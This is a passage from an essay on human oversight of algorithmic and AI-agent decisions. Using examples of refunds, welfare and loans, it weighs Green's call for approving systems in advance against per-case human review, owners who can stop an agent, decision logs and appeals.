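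Green finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision. The court allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the estimate. But the estimate is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in those cases the court's worries about its accuracy remain.

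Green would therefore make institutions justify a system before they use it. A government agency would first have to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision, that it is accurate and fair, and that any proposed human oversight works in tests. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green would still allow human oversight, but he thinks agencies should assume it doesn't work until they have evidence that it does.

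His evidence comes mostly from courts, policing and experiments with predictive scores, before today's AI agents existed. It isn't entirely one-sided, since he cites a study of a child-welfare system in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

### The case for a person who can listen

Defenders of human involvement can accept much of this and still want a person available. Green himself cites Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics and context. He also cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. On this view, claimants have an interest in being heard by someone who can respond to their reasons, even if this makes decisions no more accurate on average.

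A person can also deal with circumstances that the system's designers didn't foresee. The EDPS gives the example of a system that checks welfare eligibility. If an applicant's income records conflict with what they declared, or the applicant has hardship that no document shows, the system should pass the case to a person.

Green replies that a right to human review after the decision puts the work on people the system has already harmed. Many don't know about the right or can't use it, and the remedy may come too late. He also expects reviewers to make poor corrections. This objection is weaker for appeals than for routine approval, because an appellant can provide evidence that the system never had, such as a courier's receipt. The reviewer then has more to go on than the file the agent read.

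Approval in advance has limits too. Suppose the retailer shows that its agent is right 99% of the time and the board approves it. At 14,400 requests a day, the agent will still make about 144 wrong decisions, and the approval process does nothing for the customers affected.

### Refunds, benefits and loans

The two positions are easier to judge in particular cases. Green's own scheme is based on how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An ordinary refund needs little discretion, so a well-tested agent can decide it, and a mistake costs the customer $40 and causes some annoyance. Having a person approve each refusal would do little for the customer's dignity if that person spent 20 seconds on it. A reviewer who is available afterwards is more useful, especially during an event like the warehouse strike, when the records are wrong for every customer.

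A welfare decision is harder to automate because the rules may leave room for judgement, and a claimant who loses the payment may be unable to buy food. Green's demand for justification should come first here. A faulty method for calculating income may produce thousands of wrong refusals, and caseworkers who see them one at a time may not notice the pattern.

But a good method won't cover every claimant's situation, and an appeal that takes six weeks is little help to someone with no savings. The agency could let the system approve straightforward claims but leave any refusal to a caseworker. If it decides to stop an existing benefit, it could keep paying until it has heard the appeal. Both measures cost money, and some people will receive payments they aren't entitled to. The measures seem justified when a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful payment.

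A loan decision mainly involves predicting whether the applicant will repay. Green thinks algorithms may suit pure predictions, and a loan officer who overrides the score on instinct could make the decision less accurate or less fair. OQ wanted to see her data and remove errors. A sympathetic bank employee couldn't have helped much without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score. An applicant therefore needs an explanation of the score, a way to correct the data, and someone at the bank who can reconsider the application with the corrected score.

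In all three cases, requiring evidence that a system works before it launches protects people from a bad system, and appeals let them challenge the wrong decisions that a good system still makes. Having a person routinely approve each decision gives the least protection, unless refusals are rare or harmful enough for someone to examine them properly.

### An owner who can stop the agent

Many companies, such as One New Zealand, name an owner for each agent, but the owner also needs the power to stop the agent immediately, time to examine its results and a budget to fix problems. If the retailer's head of customer service has to ask the sales director before pausing the refund agent, they could be blamed for mistakes they couldn't stop alone. The retailer's table of decision rights lets any reviewer stop refunds, and the owner should have the same power.

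Several people may each control part of the process, so the owner also has to know who they are. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) lists risks of workplace agents, including that responsibility may become too widely spread for workers to understand or contest a decision. The study can suggest what might go wrong but not how often, because an AI model generated most of its scenarios.

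### Records that reconstruct a decision

Six months after refusing the refund for the coat, the retailer may have a new model, new instructions and different limits. Running the claim again won't show why the agent refused it, and even the same model can give different answers to the same request. An explanation that the agent writes afterwards is no substitute. The retailer should therefore save the following at the time of each decision:

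- the customer's claim, and the company records as the agent saw them
- the versions of the model, instructions and limits in use
- the result of each automated check
- the name of anyone who approved, changed or overruled the decision, with their reason
- the explanation sent to the customer, and whether any payment arrived

With this record, a reviewer can see that the scan was missing on the day of the refusal, even if the warehouse has since added it. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs wouldn't apply to the refund agent, and six months may be too short if a customer complains after seven. But the GDPR doesn't allow companies to keep personal data longer than necessary, so the retailer should base the retention period on how long customers can bring a claim, and delete the records when it ends.

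### Appeals that change the rules

A refusal message should give a reason specific enough for the customer to appeal. A customer who reads "We have no record of receiving the coat" knows to look for the courier's receipt, whereas "Your claim doesn't meet our policy" gives them nothing to answer. The message should also explain how to reach a person who can see the original evidence, has the authority to pay, and will answer by a fixed date.

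Reviewing only appeals takes much less time than reviewing every decision. Suppose the agent refuses 7,200 claims a day and 3% of those customers appeal. At ten minutes each, the 216 appeals take 36 hours, or between four and five shifts. Reviewing all 14,400 requests for two minutes each would take 480 hours.

However, an agent may be making many mistakes even if few customers appeal. Suppose reviewers uphold 50 of the 216 appeals. The retailer also checks a random sample of 500 refusals and finds ten mistakes, or 2%, which suggests about 144 wrongful refusals a day. About 94 customers a day would then lose money without a successful appeal, although with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 210. This supports Green's point that a right to appeal misses many of the people who need it.

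The retailer can use the successful appeals to help some of them. If 30 of the 50 involve a missing warehouse scan, the owner should have the agent check the courier's records before it refuses such a claim. The retailer can also search past refusals for the same problem and pay those customers without waiting for them to complain.

Appeals are also a biased sample of errors, because nobody appeals against a refund they shouldn't have received. If the retailer relaxed a rule after every successful appeal, its refusals would become more accurate, but it would lose more money to false claims. Before changing a rule, its owner should therefore test the new version on a sample of paid and refused claims that a reviewer has marked as valid or invalid.
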